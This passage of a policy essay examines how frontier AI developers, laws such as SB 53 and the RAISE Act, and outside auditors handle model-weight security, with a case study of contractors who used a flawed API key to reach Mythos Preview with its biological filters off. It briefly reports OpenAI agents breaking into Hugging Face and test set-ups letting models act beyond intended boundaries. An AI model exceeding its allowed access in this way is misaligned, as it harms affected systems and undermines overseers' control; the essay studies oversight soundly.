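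Each company promised to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models and to make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team is to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" is to assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board is to receive reports from everyone involved and oversee the fixes.

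The clauses mention cybersecurity in a list of dangerous things that models might help people do, alongside biological and chemical threats, but they do not mention weights or theft. The outside assessor checks the controls that the first promise describes, so a company could comply fully with the Accord without ever asking an outsider to check the security of its weights.

The arrangement is sound and resembles the mix of internal audit and independent review that Gomez and colleagues favour. The board committee is especially useful because it lets both kinds of reviewer report to someone above the security department. A company could include weight security by adding it to the list of controls. But the Accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so the companies' assessments may be hard to compare.

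### What the law asks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

The law therefore requires developers to disclose information about outside assessment, but it does not require an outside assessment of their security. A developer could apparently comply by accurately reporting that it makes very modest use of outsiders. However, the state can seek penalties from a large developer that does not follow its own framework, which makes the promises in it enforceable. A vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one, which may help explain why OpenAI's list contains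 no numbers.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury. On a plain reading of that clause, if a thief took the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt, and the state would lose that time to prepare.

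New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and legislators later amended, is due to take effect in January 2027. It closely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish frameworks that disclose their security practices and use of third parties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to adequately protect their most powerful general-purpose models, along with the buildings and machines that house them. One way to show compliance is to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its signatories set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, and then adopt measures to meet it.

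The code includes outside security reviews among its measures for testing those protections, but in effect it only encourages them, because companies have some discretion and may use alternatives that achieve the same purpose. By contrast, it generally expects outside evaluation of the risks from a model's abilities, with some exceptions. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the AI Act's security requirement.

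In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised continued support for state legislation. The company backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Neither subject is specific to model weights, but it would be easier to trust auditors with weights if they met a common standard.

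### The case for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for outside audits. It calls for auditors to use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The proposed audits explicitly cover model theft. It argues that publishing everything would not replace audits, because some details should stay secret and others make sense only to experts.

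Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit, while RAND's security levels describe how strong an attacker the protection should stop. A developer could therefore have excellent security that nobody had verified, or a thorough audit showing poor security.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice in AI. The auditor depends heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced developers generally and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 impossible for now. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out any important deception by the company.

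At the lowest level, an auditor checking model weights might read the company's list of copies and ask questions about it. At the next level, AAL-2, she would compare the list with storage logs and interview people the company had not chosen. At the highest level, she would have to establish that the company was not hiding a copy from her, which is extremely hard because nothing in the list would show that a copy was missing. An honest audit that reached only AAL-2 would still catch mistakes made without intent to deceive.

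Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A good result on weight security, for example, should expire when the company opens a new data centre or lets another firm run the model. They propose a body to oversee auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Several of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out the kind of assessments the paper recommends. They therefore have practical knowledge of such assessments but also an interest in a larger market for them.

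Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report by the industry's association, says outside assessments can complement internal work but cannot replace it. Brundage and colleagues could accept that, since they don't propose abolishing security teams. The practical disagreement is over who decides an assessment's scope and who controls its publication. A company can keep both decisions for itself and still call the assessment complementary.

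### Cost, skill and exposure

Cost is a weak objection to security reviews at the largest developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. A security review would cost a tiny fraction of that. The source of the money is a bigger problem than the amount. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and the Gujarat experiment showed how badly a reviewer's work can suffer when the client chooses and pays her.

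The shortage of expertise is a more serious objection. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and people from the same few groups appear in most of these projects. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners, while six researchers would struggle just to read everything that employees can see. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

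METR's earlier work at OpenAI gives some support to Krell's complaint. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another group investigated, spending a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

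A review of weight security could rely more on ordinary computer auditors, who are easier to find than specialists in deceptive models. The developer's internal auditors could explain to them how the developer trains and stores its models.

The fear of exposing secrets also has some basis. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the set-ups used by two outside testing partners had allowed models to act beyond the intended boundaries of cyber security tests. Some such tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so a careless outside tester can create a new risk.

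But that objection applies less to a security review than to the assessments the companies have already accepted. OpenAI is giving assessors access to model snapshots, source code and training data, and a reviewer of weight protection would not need most of that.

### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026 someone outside Anthropic told the company that people were using its models without permission. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it for models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable.

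The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, Mythos Preview was available through it without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The company said nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or broken into its core networks.

Reaching a model is not stealing its weights, and the contractors lost Mythos Preview as soon as Anthropic closed the route.

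The incident is still a useful test of different kinds of review, starting with the company's own monitoring. Anthropic responded quickly, but its staff apparently did not notice the misuse before the tip arrived. A weekly comparison of every key in use with its holder's assigned work would have happened at least once in the two weeks when Mythos Preview was available. The company's own staff would have to do this, because no outsider is there every week.

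A yearly inspection would probably have missed the misuse while it was happening. An inspector who checked the keys on one randomly chosen day of the year would have had about a 4% chance of arriving during those two weeks, and only a 12% chance of finding the route in use even if "several weeks" meant six. She would have done better to look for the flaw itself, which may have been there for much longer.

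A penetration test by the company's own staff or a hired firm could have found that flaw before the contractors did, but only if the test covered the contractors' platform. A company may leave such a platform out if it assumes contractors have no access to its most sensitive systems, so an internal auditor should ask which models a contractor's login can reach before agreeing to the scope of the test.

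A general certificate would probably not have prevented the incident. Its assessor might have correctly confirmed that Anthropic had a policy for suppliers and removed old accounts. The outside groups that study model behaviour would not have been checking keys either. METR's team, which arrived at Anthropic in October, could now read the internal account of such an incident and publish its own view.

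A reviewer who looked only at weight protection might correctly have passed Anthropic on the day the contractors were using Mythos Preview, because a contractor's login presumably would not have let her read the weights. Customers might then have assumed that strangers could not use the model either. Her report should therefore have separate findings on who can copy a model and who can use it.

The public's evidence that the weights were not taken is Anthropic's statement. That statement is plausible because an API key normally gives no access to the weights file. An outside reviewer could check it without seeing the weights, by confirming what the key allowed and comparing the amount of outgoing data logged in those weeks with the size of the model.
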